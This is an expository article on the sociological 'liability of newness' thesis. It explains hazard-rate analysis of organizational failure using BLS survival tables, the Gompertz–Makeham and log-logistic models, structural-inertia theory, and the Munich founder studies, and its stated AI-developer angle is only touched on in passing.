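# The liability of newness: why young organizations fail more often, and whether new frontier AI developers are less safe

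## Why new organizations were expected to fail more often (1965)

The liability of newness is the claim that an organization's risk of failure is highest at founding and falls steadily with age. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea in 1965 in *Social Structure and Organizations*, where he argued that young organizations face problems that older ones have mostly overcome. Their members are still learning their jobs, have not settled into working habits, and hardly know one another, and few outsiders have much reason to deal with them.

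The idea became standard. Singh and Lumsden (1990) listed the liability of newness among six approaches to organizational mortality in their review of organizational ecology, the study of how populations of organizations grow and die out. *Arthur Stinchcombe's "liability of newness"* (Abatecola, Cafferata and Poggesi, 2012) examines the idea's influence on management research. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because several frontier AI developers (organizations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day) are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

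Stinchcombe was writing about survival, and the official business statistics that bear on his claim also measure survival. This is different from safety, because a firm can go bankrupt without hurting anybody and a profitable one can run a dangerous plant for decades.

### Four weaknesses

The passage on newness takes up about three pages of a long chapter in the *Handbook of Organizations*, edited by James March. The chapter covers a much wider subject, which is how society and the life inside organizations affect each other. *Social Structure & Organizations*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, outlines the chapter's argument as starting from what scholars now call imprinting, in which organizations take on a form from the society of their founding years and often keep it despite efforts to change them. Newness helps explain why old forms last, because a better design that requires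 a new organization has to be much better before its benefits outweigh the organization's early weakness.

The definition of an organization in the reprint, Stinchcombe (2000), *Social structure and organizations*, covers armies and political parties, which function continuously and have fairly specific purposes. It excludes families, ethnic groups, whole societies, and arrangements people set up for one short-run purpose, such as a candidate's campaign committee.

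He wrote that, as a general rule, more new organizations fail than old ones, and he gave four reasons. One is that people in a new organization have to learn new roles, and nobody inside can teach them. In an established medical clinic, for example, a departing head nurse can spend a month with her successor, teaching her technique and also which doctor wants a call at night, which complaints are serious, and whom to keep happy. A newly opened clinic has no departing head nurse, so its owners must hire people who learned their skills elsewhere or train them on the job, and put up with mistakes in the meantime.

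Somebody also has to invent those roles, settle how they fit together and decide what to reward or punish. Stinchcombe argued that this takes time and causes worry, conflict and temporary inefficiency. At the new clinic, the receptionist and the nurse each assume that the other reorders vaccines, and the clinic runs out. Or the partners pay doctors by the number of patients they see and discover six months later that the average appointment has shrunk to six minutes. An older clinic has already made these mistakes and has a routine for each task, which is a shared, repeated way of doing it that does not depend on one person's improvisation.

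The people in a new organization are also often strangers, with little evidence about whether they can trust one another. Suppose the clinic's partners have known their bookkeeper for three weeks. They can require two signatures for every payment, which is slow, or give her the bank login and risk theft or mistakes. Colleagues who have worked together for ten years rarely face that choice, because they already know who is honest and careful.

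The last weakness is in a new organization's relations with outsiders. An old organization has stable ties to the people who use its services, and those people have arranged their habits around it. Patients already have a doctor, and they know how to book, what a visit costs and which receptionist will find them an early appointment. Suppliers give the old clinic thirty days to pay but ask the new one for cash. The new clinic's medicine has to be better by enough to make patients change their habits, and the clinic has to stay solvent while they decide.

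Stinchcombe thought these problems were worse for a new kind of organization than for a new organization of a familiar kind. The founders of a new clinic can copy an existing one, nursing schools turn out people who roughly know the work, and patients already know what a clinic is for. But when someone opens a country's first blood bank, there are no experienced blood-bank technicians to hire, hospitals have no procedure for ordering, and donors do not know what will happen to them. The two kinds of newness can also occur separately, as when an old hospital sets up the blood bank and brings its payroll, its reputation and a staff who know each other well to an unfamiliar task.

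Stinchcombe argued that this weakness varies with social conditions. New roles are easier to learn where founders can hire people who already have the general skills they need. A workforce used to taking responsibility gets through the confusion of the early months faster. Strangers can cooperate sooner where law and shared moral rules let them trust people outside their families, and customers are easier to win where they have little loyalty to their existing suppliers. Across a whole society, he expected people to found new organizations at a higher rate, and those organizations to be more likely to last, where there was literacy and advanced schooling, cities, a money economy, political revolution, and a social life already dense with organizations.

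Stinchcombe proposed a general rule and gave reasons for it, but he did not test it. He did not follow organizations from founding to failure, estimate how much riskier the first year is than the tenth, or say when an organization stops being new. The four weaknesses need not fade at the same pace (colleagues may come to trust one another within months, while a customer base can take years), so his argument does not strictly require the smooth decline in failure rates that later became associated with him. If founders start with enough money to cover early losses, failures might come late, and researchers in the 1990s reported roughly this pattern when they found a delayed peak. His conditions also make the rule hard to refute, since a weak effect in a rich, well-schooled country could count as confirmation. Tiantian Yang and Howard Aldrich later objected that researchers had tested his argument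 by using an organization's age as a stand-in for the weaknesses themselves.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

Even the plain version, that risk falls with age, takes some care to check. The usual starting point is a cohort, a group of organizations that opened in the same period. The share of the cohort still operating at each age is its survival curve, which starts at 100 percent and can only go down. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in a short period, given survival up to that period. With yearly figures, and with *S*(*t*) for the share surviving to age *t*, the hazard rate in year *t* is

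1 − *S*(*t*) / *S*(*t* − 1).

A business that closed in its second year cannot close again in its fifth, so the failure rate for the fifth year should be the number of businesses that closed that year divided by the number still open at the end of the fourth.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the private-sector establishments of March 2013 for ten years. (An establishment is roughly one place of business, and a firm may have many.) Of these, 79.6 percent were still open in March 2014 and 68.9 percent in March 2015. The hazard rate for the second year, meaning the share of the remaining establishments that closed during it, was therefore 13.4 percent (10.7 / 79.6). The right-hand column below shows this rate for every year.

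| Year of life | Still open at end of year (%) | Hazard rate during year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 42.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 39.9 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 37.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 34.7 | 7.7 |

The hazard rate falls every year for the first six years, from about one in five to about one in thirteen. After that it varies between 5.8 and 8.4 percent without a clear direction. These data support the direction of the 1965 rule, but most of the fall comes early, and the word "steadily" fits less well after the sixth year.

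People usually summarize such figures by saying that half of new businesses close within five years. That is true of this cohort, in which 49.4 percent had closed, but it is almost no help in measuring age dependence, the way the hazard rate changes with age. The five-year survival rate is the product of five yearly survival rates, and their order doesn't affect the result. If the five hazard rates were reversed, so that the safest year came first and the most dangerous last, the same number of businesses would survive five years. A constant hazard rate of 12.7 percent a year would also produce the same five-year figure.

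| Age in years | Actual cohort, falling risk (% open) | Constant risk (% open) | Same risks reversed, rising (% open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 82.4 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

The three histories differ in every row except the last, so the five-year figure alone is not enough to distinguish them. A flattening survival curve is not enough either, because the constant-risk curve also flattens. It loses 12.7 points in the first year and 7.4 in the fifth because fewer businesses are left to close.

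*22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of the Bureau's data to March 2025 by the loan marketplace LendingTree, reports that 22.1 percent of new businesses fail within one year, 48.6 percent within five and 65.3 percent within ten. The article mistakenly describes these figures as failure rates that increase with time. They are running totals of closures, which cannot decrease even if the surviving businesses become less likely to close each year.

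Those three numbers also can't be used to calculate hazard rates, because they come from separate cohorts, which opened in the years ending March 2024, March 2020 and March 2015. In LendingTree's state rankings, Washington has the lowest one-year failure rate in the country (17.5 percent) and the highest five-year rate (57.8 percent). Washington's businesses may become unusually fragile in their second year, or the ones that opened around 2019 may have had a worse time than the ones that opened around 2023. Numbers from different cohorts are not enough to separate these explanations.

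All members of a single cohort reach a given age in the same calendar year, so their data alone can't separate the effect of age from the effect of that year. In one cohort of businesses in mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a drop in the share still operating from 65.9 percent in March 2015 to 50.6 percent in March 2016. The third-year hazard rate was therefore 23.2 percent, higher than the first-year rate of 20.6 percent. This could mean that the risk peaks late, but it could equally mean that the industry had a bad year when these businesses were in their third year.

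The remedy is to compare cohorts from different years. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy* reports that survival generally follows a similar path whatever the birth year. For example, in Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 453,134 of the 1994 cohort's 569,419 establishments (79.6 percent) survived the first year, the same share as in the 2013 cohort. By March 2017, 102,360 were left. The hazard rate after the first year averaged about 6.5 percent a year, and in the last eight years, when the survivors were between 15 and 23 years old, it ranged from 3.8 to 5.6 percent. Timing still matters a little. Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) compares start-up cohorts around the Great Recession and concludes that starting in a recession can raise the chance of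 failure.

### Censoring and left truncation

At the end of the Bureau's ten-year table, 34.7 percent of the cohort is still open. Each of these businesses has lasted at least ten years, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Statisticians call such cases censored because observation ended before the businesses closed.

Leaving out businesses that are still open distorts the hazard rates. Of 1,000 establishments that follow the table, 653 have closed after ten years. An analyst who studies only those 653 will find that 204 of them, or 31 percent, closed in the first year, when the true first-year hazard rate was 20.4 percent. By the tenth year only 29 businesses remain in the analyst's sample, and all of them close that year, so the hazard rate comes out at 100 percent. The analyst would report a danger in later life that does not exist. The correct method keeps every business in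 the denominator while it is being observed. If a business is still open when observation ends, it is removed without being counted as a failure.

Left truncation, the opposite problem, arises when a business comes under observation only after surviving for a while, so businesses that failed sooner never appear in the data. For example, a trade directory first printed in 1950 might list a firm founded in 1935. The entry is evidence about survival only from age fifteen onward, because the directory omits firms founded in 1935 that closed before 1950. If a researcher counts the listed firm as at risk of failure since 1935, the early years look far safer than they were. To avoid this, researchers should count each firm as at risk only from the age at which it enters the record.

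Of the two errors, this one is the bigger problem for the liability of newness, because it hides the failures that the theory predicts. The official figures probably contain some of it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau dates a business from the first quarter in which it reports employees, and sorts businesses by age each March. By definition, no business can close while in the "less than one year" class. A shop that opens in May and shuts the following January therefore seems to be left out of the annual cohorts. The table's "first year" runs from a business's first March to its second, so a business may already have been open for eleven months when that year begins.

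Quarterly records give an idea of how many closures the March counts miss. Knaup (2004), in *Characteristics of Survival*, tracked US establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 and found the largest drop within six months, by which time 13 percent were no longer operating. Many such closures would fall between two March counts, so the 20.4 percent for the first year is probably too low for the first twelve months, and the true decline in risk may be steeper than the table suggests. March-to-March counts also cannot show whether the risk of closing is highest on opening day or some months later.

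A plainer case in the same data is the class of businesses "born before March 1993." The linked records begin in the third quarter of 1992, so the Bureau has no birth dates for older businesses and groups them together. Grimoldby (2026) notes in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that they made up 14 percent of US private establishments in March 2025 and employed 38 percent of the workers. All of them are survivors, and the businesses from the same period that failed are missing.

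### Establishments and firms

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) defines an establishment as a unit that makes goods or provides services, usually in one place and with one main activity. A firm is a legal business and may consist of several establishments. If a pharmacy chain opens another shop, the survival table gains a new establishment, but the firm has only expanded. The Bureau measures a firm's age from its oldest establishment, so opening a shop does not make the chain younger.

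The distinction matters because Stinchcombe wrote about organizations, and a branch is a poor example of a new one. A chain's two-hundredth pharmacy opens with a manual, a manager from another shop and suppliers who have dealt with the parent for years. It has perhaps one of his four weaknesses in full and another in part. A table that mixes branches with independent start-ups should therefore understate the risk of being new. But a chain can also close a disappointing branch quickly, whereas an owner with only one shop may hang on for years, which would bias the table in the opposite direction.

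The available comparisons do not settle whether new branches survive longer than new firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) counted only completely new firms with a single establishment, from the second quarter of 1998, and found that 66 percent survived two years and 44 percent survived four. The four-year figure is well below the 55.3 percent for all establishments in the 2013 cohort, as one would expect if branches are safer. But only about 60 percent of Knaup's wider group from the same 1998 quarter survived two years, a lower rate than for the new firms. Differences in the years covered and in what each count included could explain either gap.

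An organization exits when its independent existence ends through closure, merger or absorption, and only some exits are failures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records a death when an establishment drops out of the database or has no employees for four quarters in a row. This includes both a bankrupt restaurant and a profitable one that closed because its owner retired and could not find a buyer. The waiting period keeps seasonal shutdowns out of the count but delays the death figures by three quarters. When the Bureau reported 323,000 births for the first quarter of 2026, its most recent figure for deaths was 310,000, for the second quarter of 2025.

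The records also cover only part of what the 1965 chapter was about. An army or a new church is an organization in Stinchcombe's sense, but the survival table includes neither. The records come from unemployment insurance filings, which mostly don't cover self-employed people or religious organizations. In early 2026 the Bureau used 9.5 million of 12.4 million reports, leaving out government, private households and units with no employees.

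## The first tests on unions, newspapers and charities (1982–1993)

Sociologists began systematic tests of Stinchcombe's rule in the early 1980s, when they worked out how to follow whole populations of organizations from founding to exit. They started with newspapers, labor unions and semiconductor makers, and later studied charities. These researchers all measured survival, and none measured whether young organizations cause more harm.

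Researchers had long studied business failure, usually by collecting failed firms and asking what had gone wrong. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, gives the example of the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet, which blamed unsuitable managerial experience for 48.5 percent of 7,919 business failures in 1977 and incompetence for another 44.6 percent. Figures like these leave out the inexperienced managers whose firms survived, just as the ages of failed firms leave out the young firms that survived. If half of all managers are inexperienced, they will run about half of the failed firms even if experience makes no difference.

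### Newspapers, unions and semiconductor makers

Glenn Carroll and Jacques Delacroix published the first of the new tests in 1982, on newspapers in Argentina and Ireland. Newspapers suit this work because every issue is dated, so researchers can often tell when a paper started and stopped, even if it lasted only a few months. Carroll treats the records for both countries as complete populations. His charts of newspaper foundings cover 1800 to 1900 for Argentina and 1800 to 1975 for Ireland.

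Complete records reduce left truncation because they include the short-lived papers. Political turmoil affected when people founded newspapers in both countries, and it could easily have closed some too. Because the papers were founded across a century or more, a researcher can compare five-year-old papers in quiet and turbulent times. Carroll and Delacroix found that the risk of death fell as newspapers grew older.

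In *The Liability of Newness* (1983), John Freeman, Carroll and Michael Hannan extended the test to national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. These organizations have little in common. A union depends on its members' dues, while a semiconductor firm sells components that may be worthless within a year, so a pattern that appears in both is unlikely to be peculiar to one trade.

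The risk of death fell with age in all three populations. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan also found that being small and being big each carried separate risks, but the decline with age remained after they allowed for size, historical period and differences among the organizations in each population. In *Research*, a summary of his own work, Hannan says that many later studies repeated the result, although he and two colleagues found the opposite in 1994 when they tracked how each organization's size changed over its life.

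Carroll's 1983 paper reviewed the older research on business deaths and reanalyzed data on a mix of retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers. The risk of death fell with age among these businesses too. In 1984 he wrote that death rates consistently declined with age, with the possible exception of trade associations, where a preliminary analysis by Howard Aldrich and Udo Staber seemed to show the risk rising.

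The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this applied to organizations that matter. He argued that large organizations rarely die and that society does not let schools go out of business. Carroll replied with a 1932 study of colleges in 16 American states, which found that 412 of the 516 colleges founded had died by 1927. The share that died ranged from 58 percent in New York to 100 percent in Arkansas. He also pointed out that only 53.6 percent of the companies on the 1955 Fortune 500 list were still there in the same form in 1975.

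The college figures are a good answer to Perrow's claim about schools. The Fortune figure is weaker, because a company can drop off a list of the largest firms by shrinking or merging. None of these figures can show whether young organizations fail more often, because they are totals that don't separate organizations by age.

### The Gompertz–Makeham curve

To describe how risk changes with age, the researchers borrowed a formula that actuaries had devised for human deaths, the Gompertz–Makeham hazard:

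h(*t*) = *a* + *b* · exp(*ct*)

Here *t* is the organization's age and h(*t*) is its hazard rate at that age. The background risk, *a*, is the same at every age and includes events such as a fire or a ruinous lawsuit. The extra risk on opening day is *b*, so the hazard rate starts at *a* + *b*. The parameter *c* sets how fast the extra risk grows or shrinks with age.

For adult humans *c* is positive, so the risk of death rises with age. The liability of newness requires a positive *b* and a negative *c*. The extra risk then shrinks by the same proportion every year, and the total falls towards *a* without reaching it. If *b* or *c* were zero, age would make no difference, so testing Stinchcombe's rule means checking whether the estimates of *b* and *c* differ from zero in the right directions.

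Carroll's summary of the early results gives the direction of the age effect and not its size. The American establishments of March 2013 can show what the parameters mean in practice. A curve with *a* = 7 percent, *b* = 13.4 percent and *c* = −0.6 stays within 1.4 percentage points of their recorded closure rate in each of the ten years. (This is a simplification, which counts *t* in completed years and treats each yearly rate as the hazard at that point.)

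| Year of life | Recorded closure rate (%) | Extra risk from newness, on the curve (%) | Total risk, on the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

On this curve, a new establishment is about three times as likely to close in a year as an old one. The extra risk halves roughly every fourteen months, and by the fifth year only 9 percent of it is left. If *c* were −0.1 and the starting risk were the same, the extra risk would take about seven years to halve, and an organization would still have a noticeably higher risk of closing in its teens.

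Without the background risk *a*, the hazard would shrink so fast that some organizations would never die. In the example, the extra risk over an endless life adds up to −*b*/*c*, or 0.22, so the share of corner shops that would never die is exp(−0.22), or about 80 percent.

Researchers estimate the three parameters by finding the values that make the recorded histories most probable. For a newspaper that closed at age four, the calculation uses the probability of surviving four years and then closing. For one that was still printing when the records ended, it uses only the probability of surviving that long. Left truncation still makes the estimate of *b* too low.

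A bigger limitation is that the Gompertz–Makeham hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat, so it cannot represent a risk that rises and then falls. Suppose that newspapers are safest in their first six months, while the founders' money lasts, and most at risk in their second year. A researcher who fits only this curve to their histories may still get a negative *c*, because the long decline after the second year outweighs the short rise before it. That estimate would wrongly suggest that risk is highest at founding.

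This matters because, according to Carroll, the formula was becoming the field's standard baseline. Yang and Aldrich (2017) report that as the research grew, some analysts found that failure rates rose in an organization's early months and then fell over most of the rest of its life. The early studies therefore support the claim that old organizations fail less often than young ones much better than they support the claim that the risk is highest on the first day.

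Researchers could guard against this by trying other curves. Among US national labor unions between 1836 and 1985, several other models fit better than the simpler Gompertz curve, which has no background risk. The risk still fell steadily with age, so at least for unions, the result did not depend on the formula. Singh and Lumsden add that Hannan still found a decline when he allowed for unobserved heterogeneity, meaning unrecorded differences in quality between organizations.

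### Closures and mergers

Carroll explains that the early ecologists counted any loss of a distinctive organization as a death, whatever the cause, so a semiconductor firm whose founders sold it at a large profit was classed the same as a bankrupt one.

Freeman, Carroll and Hannan therefore also estimated a separate hazard rate for each kind of exit. These rates add up to the total. Suppose that 200 newspapers reach age three, and in the following year 10 close and 6 merge into other papers. The hazard is 5 percent for closure, 3 percent for merger, and 8 percent overall. In the closure estimate, a paper that merges counts as at risk until the day of the merger and then drops out, just as a paper still printing drops out when the records end.

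They found a liability of newness in each population, but its pattern differed between closures and mergers. The union records from 1836 to 1985 distinguish disbanding, absorption into another union and merger. The risk of each fell with age, so the decline in the overall risk of a union ending was not just a decline in takeovers.

Estimating separate hazards for closure and merger still assumes that the newspapers that merged would otherwise have been no more likely to close than those that didn't merge. If owners of failing newspapers usually find a buyer in the last few weeks, many business failures will appear in the data as mergers, and the closure rate will understate how often newspapers failed. If this happens more often to old newspapers, because they have subscribers worth buying, then part of the fall in closures with age comes from failing newspapers merging instead of closing.

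### Reliability, accountability and inertia

These tests showed that the risk of failure fell with age, but not why. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman offered an explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. They started from what people want from an organization they deal with, whereas Stinchcombe had listed the weaknesses of new organizations.

They argued that formal organizations have two advantages over looser groups. One is reliability, or delivering what they promise on time and at the promised quality. Customers, members and investors may value this more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle and kept reserve aircraft to do so. On June 12, 1961, Eastern flew an extra plane for a single passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight,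 and the publicity more than paid for the trip.

The other advantage is accountability. An organization can document how it spent its resources and which rules and decisions led to an outcome. Hannan and Freeman thought the pressure for accountability is strongest where a product or service involves serious risk. In medicine, as Kelly and Amburgey put it, people want a licensed doctor who uses accepted procedures, and a hospital's ability to show that its doctors followed them may matter more than whether the patient fully recovers.

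Accountability is therefore different from safety, and an organization can have either without the other. A hospital with perfect records, for example, can still have a high death rate. In the theory, accountability helps an organization survive because outsiders reward it.

Hannan and Freeman argued that reliable and accountable organizations are more likely to survive because outsiders prefer them. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to do things in much the same way from one day to the next, which they called reproducibility. If a hospital's nurses fill in a different form every week, nobody can promise how long admission will take or work out later why a patient got the wrong drug. Hannan and Freeman expected reproducibility to grow with age, as people learn their roles, settle their routines and build ties with outsiders. The risk of death should therefore fall as an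 organization gets older.

Standard procedures make an organization dependable, but they also make it resist change, because they create people who know the procedures, owe their position to them and want to keep them. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia. An old organization can change and still have high inertia in their sense, if it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A union that takes ten years to reorganize may be safe in an industry that changes every fifty years but in serious trouble in one that changes every five.

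The theory applies mainly to an organization's core, which Hannan and Freeman defined as its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology, and broad choice of customers and ways of reaching them. Joint ventures and mergers between similar firms belong to the periphery, where change should be easier and less harmful.

Kelly and Amburgey describe two Canadian studies that found evidence against the claim that older organizations change less. One covered 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto from 1970 to 1982, and the other covered 756 day care centers there from 1971 to 1989. In both, organizations became more likely to change their core features as they aged. Kelly and Amburgey note that both kinds of organization were fairly new, so even the oldest ones may not have been old enough for inertia to set in. If so, inertia takes longer to develop than death rates take to fall, which makes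 it harder to argue that one process produces both.

### What happens when an old organization reorganizes

The theory has a testable implication. If age protects an organization by making its structure reproducible, replacing that structure should remove the protection. After a major reorganization, people have to learn new roles again, the old routines no longer fit, and some customers and suppliers have to be won over again. For a while, an old organization should be more likely to fail, as a new one is.

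On the curve, this means setting *t* back to zero. With the parameters from the 2013 cohort, an establishment in its tenth year has a 7.1 percent risk of closing. If a reorganization completely reset *t*, the risk would go back up to 20.4 percent and then decline as before. The establishment's chance of closing over the next three years would be about 39 percent, compared with about 20 percent if it had not reorganized.

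A complete reset is an extreme case. A weekly newspaper that becomes a daily needs new printing schedules, more reporters and a different delivery system, but it keeps its name, its building and its well-known editor. Its risk of failure should therefore rise by less than it would after a complete reset.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the idea in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), using data on 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. They modeled the hazard of failure together with the rate at which newspapers changed. Change immediately increased the hazard of failure, as the theory predicted. The size of the effect varied with the type of change and over time.

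*Resetting the Clock* also found that a newspaper's rate of change depended on how often it had changed before and how long ago the last change was. Kelly and Amburgey use the word momentum for organizations' tendency to repeat the kinds of change they have already made. They cite a study of Fortune 500 companies in which firms that had made one type of merger became more likely to make another of the same type. Momentum is dangerous when each change resets the clock, because an organization that reorganizes every two years might never get past the risky early part of the curve, whatever its age.

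Some of the increase in risk after Finnish newspapers made changes may come from the trouble that prompted the changes. Newspapers that are losing readers have more reason to change than successful ones, and they are also more likely to close. A long record of dates is not enough to rule this out, because a newspaper can be in trouble for years before it closes.

Other tests of the corollary gave mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey studied US airlines from 1962 to 1985 and found that changes in strategy were unrelated to survival. They also describe Heather Haveman's 1990 study of California savings and loan associations, in which three core changes raised the risk of failure and five did not. In a 1986 study by Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker, changes in service area and sponsorship raised the risk, but changes in goals and structure did not.

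The airline result may partly reflect the method. Kelly and Amburgey assumed that the damage from change accumulates, so they counted all the changes an airline had made to date. If the damage is large at first and then fades, this count misses much of it, because it gives a change made fifteen years ago the same weight as one made last month. But the method can't explain why, in a single study, some core changes were dangerous and others harmless. The nature of a change matters as well as the disruption it causes. For example, a newspaper that moves to a city with twice as many readers may have a terrible first year and still be better off.

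Hannan later found support for the corollary among young companies too. His Stanford project followed nearly 200 technology firms in Silicon Valley. Changing the basic terms of the employment relationship seriously disrupted these firms and made them more likely to fail, so reorganizing can apparently harm a firm well before it is old.

### Charities and outside approval

Hannan and Freeman's theory is hard to use for finding causes. It holds that structures become more reproducible as an organization learns and as outsiders come to accept it. Both processes should make the risk of failure fall with age, so a falling hazard rate is equally good evidence for either.

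Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, tried to separate two explanations for why young organizations fail more often, using a population of voluntary social service organizations. The first explanation is that they lack external legitimacy, meaning that outsiders don't yet accept them as proper and dependable. The researchers measured legitimacy by whether an organization was listed in the community directory, whether it had a charitable registration number, and how large its board was when it began. The second explanation is that new organizations die because their roles and working relationships are unsettled. If so, internal changes that unsettle them again should raise the death rate.

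All three indicators of legitimacy were associated with significantly lower death rates. Most of the internal changes had no relation to death rates. The exception was a change of chief executive, which lowered the risk. If learning new roles were the main danger, a new chief executive should have raised the risk, because that role is the most important one to learn. Singh and colleagues suggested that replacing the chief executive may help an organization adapt, and concluded that a lack of institutional support is one important reason for the liability of newness.

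This result is a problem for the view that immature routines are the main cause. Three of Stinchcombe's four weaknesses are internal to the organization and one concerns its relations with outsiders. In this population, the evidence supported the external weakness more strongly. But there are several reasons to be cautious about the result.

The study's internal measures recorded whether something had changed, which is only an indirect guide to whether routines worked. A charity may go ten years without an internal change because its procedures are excellent or because nobody has noticed that they are bad. With the legitimacy measures, some of the apparent benefit of outside approval may come from good internal organization, since a well-run group is probably quicker to apply for registration and better at persuading busy people to join its board. A large board may also bring money and contacts,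 which would help even if nobody outside cared who was on it.

Another limit of the 1986 study is that it looked at social service charities. These often depend on donors and public agencies, who cannot easily judge the quality of the work and have to rely on signs such as a registration number. Routines might matter much more for survival in a business such as an airline, where customers quickly notice bad ones because planes leave late, but the study can't show whether they do.

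Even with these doubts, the result weakens the inference that an organization that survives must be competent. A new night shelter can have a charity number, a directory listing and a twelve-member board, but no agreed procedure for when a resident overdoses. If its funders never notice, the shelter may stay open for years without one.

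## Evidence that the risk of failure peaks after a delay (1990–1991)

The Gompertz–Makeham curve cannot show a risk that peaks some time after founding. Around 1990, researchers in Germany and the United States used more flexible methods and found such a peak. They called this pattern, in which the risk of failure starts low, peaks and then falls, the liability of adolescence. These studies measured how long businesses lasted and included no data on safety.

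In *Organizational Mortality* (1990), Brüderl and Schüßler tested Stinchcombe's rule on business registrations from the Munich area and found that the risk of closing rose before it fell. They concluded that the liability of newness describes business deaths poorly, according to *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, an article in *The Pakistan Development Review*.

### The Munich founders

The same research group then interviewed founders for *Determinanten der Überlebenschancen neugegründeter Kleinbetriebe* (determinants of the survival chances of newly founded small businesses; Brüderl, Preisendörfer and Baumann, 1991). They drew a random sample of about 6,000 from nearly 30,000 business registrations in Munich and Upper Bavaria in 1985 and 1986. They oversampled businesses that had already closed because they expected those founders to be less willing to talk. In early 1990 they interviewed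 1,849 founders, 34 percent of whom had closed their business, about the same share as in the full register.

A register is a good place to look for early failures. *Organizational Mortality of Small Firms* (Preisendörfer and Voss, 1990) uses the region's registrations from 1980 to 1984. It contrasts the register with Dun & Bradstreet's credit files, which can miss a business that fails before it asks for credit.

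The Munich researchers found that the risk of closing rose during the first year, peaked after nine to twelve months and then fell continuously. The yearly figures do not show this early rise. The table shows the share of businesses that had closed by the end of each year and the resulting hazard rate.

| Year of life | Closed by end of year (%) | Hazard rate during year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.0 |
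| 2 | 24 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 34 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 37 | 4.5 |

In this table, the risk of failure is highest in the first year and falls each year after, which is consistent with Stinchcombe's argument. The delayed peak appears only when researchers divide the first year into shorter periods.

A peak at ten months is too small a correction to matter for predicting whether a one-year-old business will outlast a ten-year-old one, but it matters more for explaining the risk. If new organizations fail because their people are strangers and their routines are unsettled, the risk should be highest in the first weeks, when both problems are at their worst. Something seems to protect businesses during those weeks, or at least to delay the consequences.

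The protection was only partial, as Brüderl and colleagues describe the risk as already relatively high at the beginning, before it climbed further. They also left out people who had registered a business but never started trading, which makes sense in a study of operating businesses but removes some of the earliest failures. Researchers have since argued that the delayed peak disappears when they follow ventures from conception. The founders themselves reported the closure dates, and some were recalling events from four years earlier.

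Knaup's quarterly records for American establishments fit less well with a peak this late, because the largest drop came within six months. But those records measure age from when an establishment first has employees, and the owner may have worked alone for a while before that. If so, an establishment six months old in Knaup's records could be most of a year old by the Munich measure.

### The log-logistic curve

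To describe the rise and fall, the Munich researchers used the log-logistic hazard:

h(*t*) = *λp*(*λt*)^(*p*−1) / (1 + (*λt*)^*p*)

As before, *t* is age and h(*t*) is the hazard rate at that age. Half of all businesses have closed by age 1/*λ*, whatever the value of *p*, so a larger *λ* means earlier closures. The parameter *p* determines the shape of the hazard curve.

For very young businesses *λt* is close to zero, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the top controls the result. If *p* is above 1, the top grows with age and the hazard rises. Later the bottom grows faster than the top, and the hazard falls. The turning point comes from the slope of the logarithm of h(*t*), which is

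(*p* − 1 − (*λt*)^*p*) / (*t*(1 + (*λt*)^*p*)).

This is positive while (*λt*)^*p* is less than *p* − 1 and negative afterwards, so the hazard peaks at age

*t** = (*p* − 1)^(1/*p*) / *λ*.

If *p* is 1 or less, the hazard falls at every age. The curve can therefore represent either pattern, and the estimate of *p* shows which one fits the data. The next table compares two invented populations with *λ* = 0.1 per month. In both, half of the businesses have closed by the tenth month.

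| Age in months | Monthly hazard, *p* = 1 (%) | Monthly hazard, *p* = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Whenever *p* is above 1, the curve sets the hazard on opening day to exactly zero, regardless of the data. It also allows only one peak, so it cannot represent a risk that rises again in old age.

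A subtler problem is that the log-logistic curve ties the timing of the peak to the share of businesses that have already closed. At the peak, that share is always 1 − 1/*p*, or half if *p* is 2. In Munich the peak came when at most 14 percent had closed, which would make *p* about 1.16. With that *p* and a peak at twelve months, about 51 percent of the businesses would have closed after five years, but the actual figure was 37 percent.

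Brüderl and colleagues got around this by adding a third parameter, *b*, which multiplies the whole curve, raising or lowering the risk without changing when it peaks. The resulting curve fit their data well. They then let *b* depend on the characteristics of each business and its founder.

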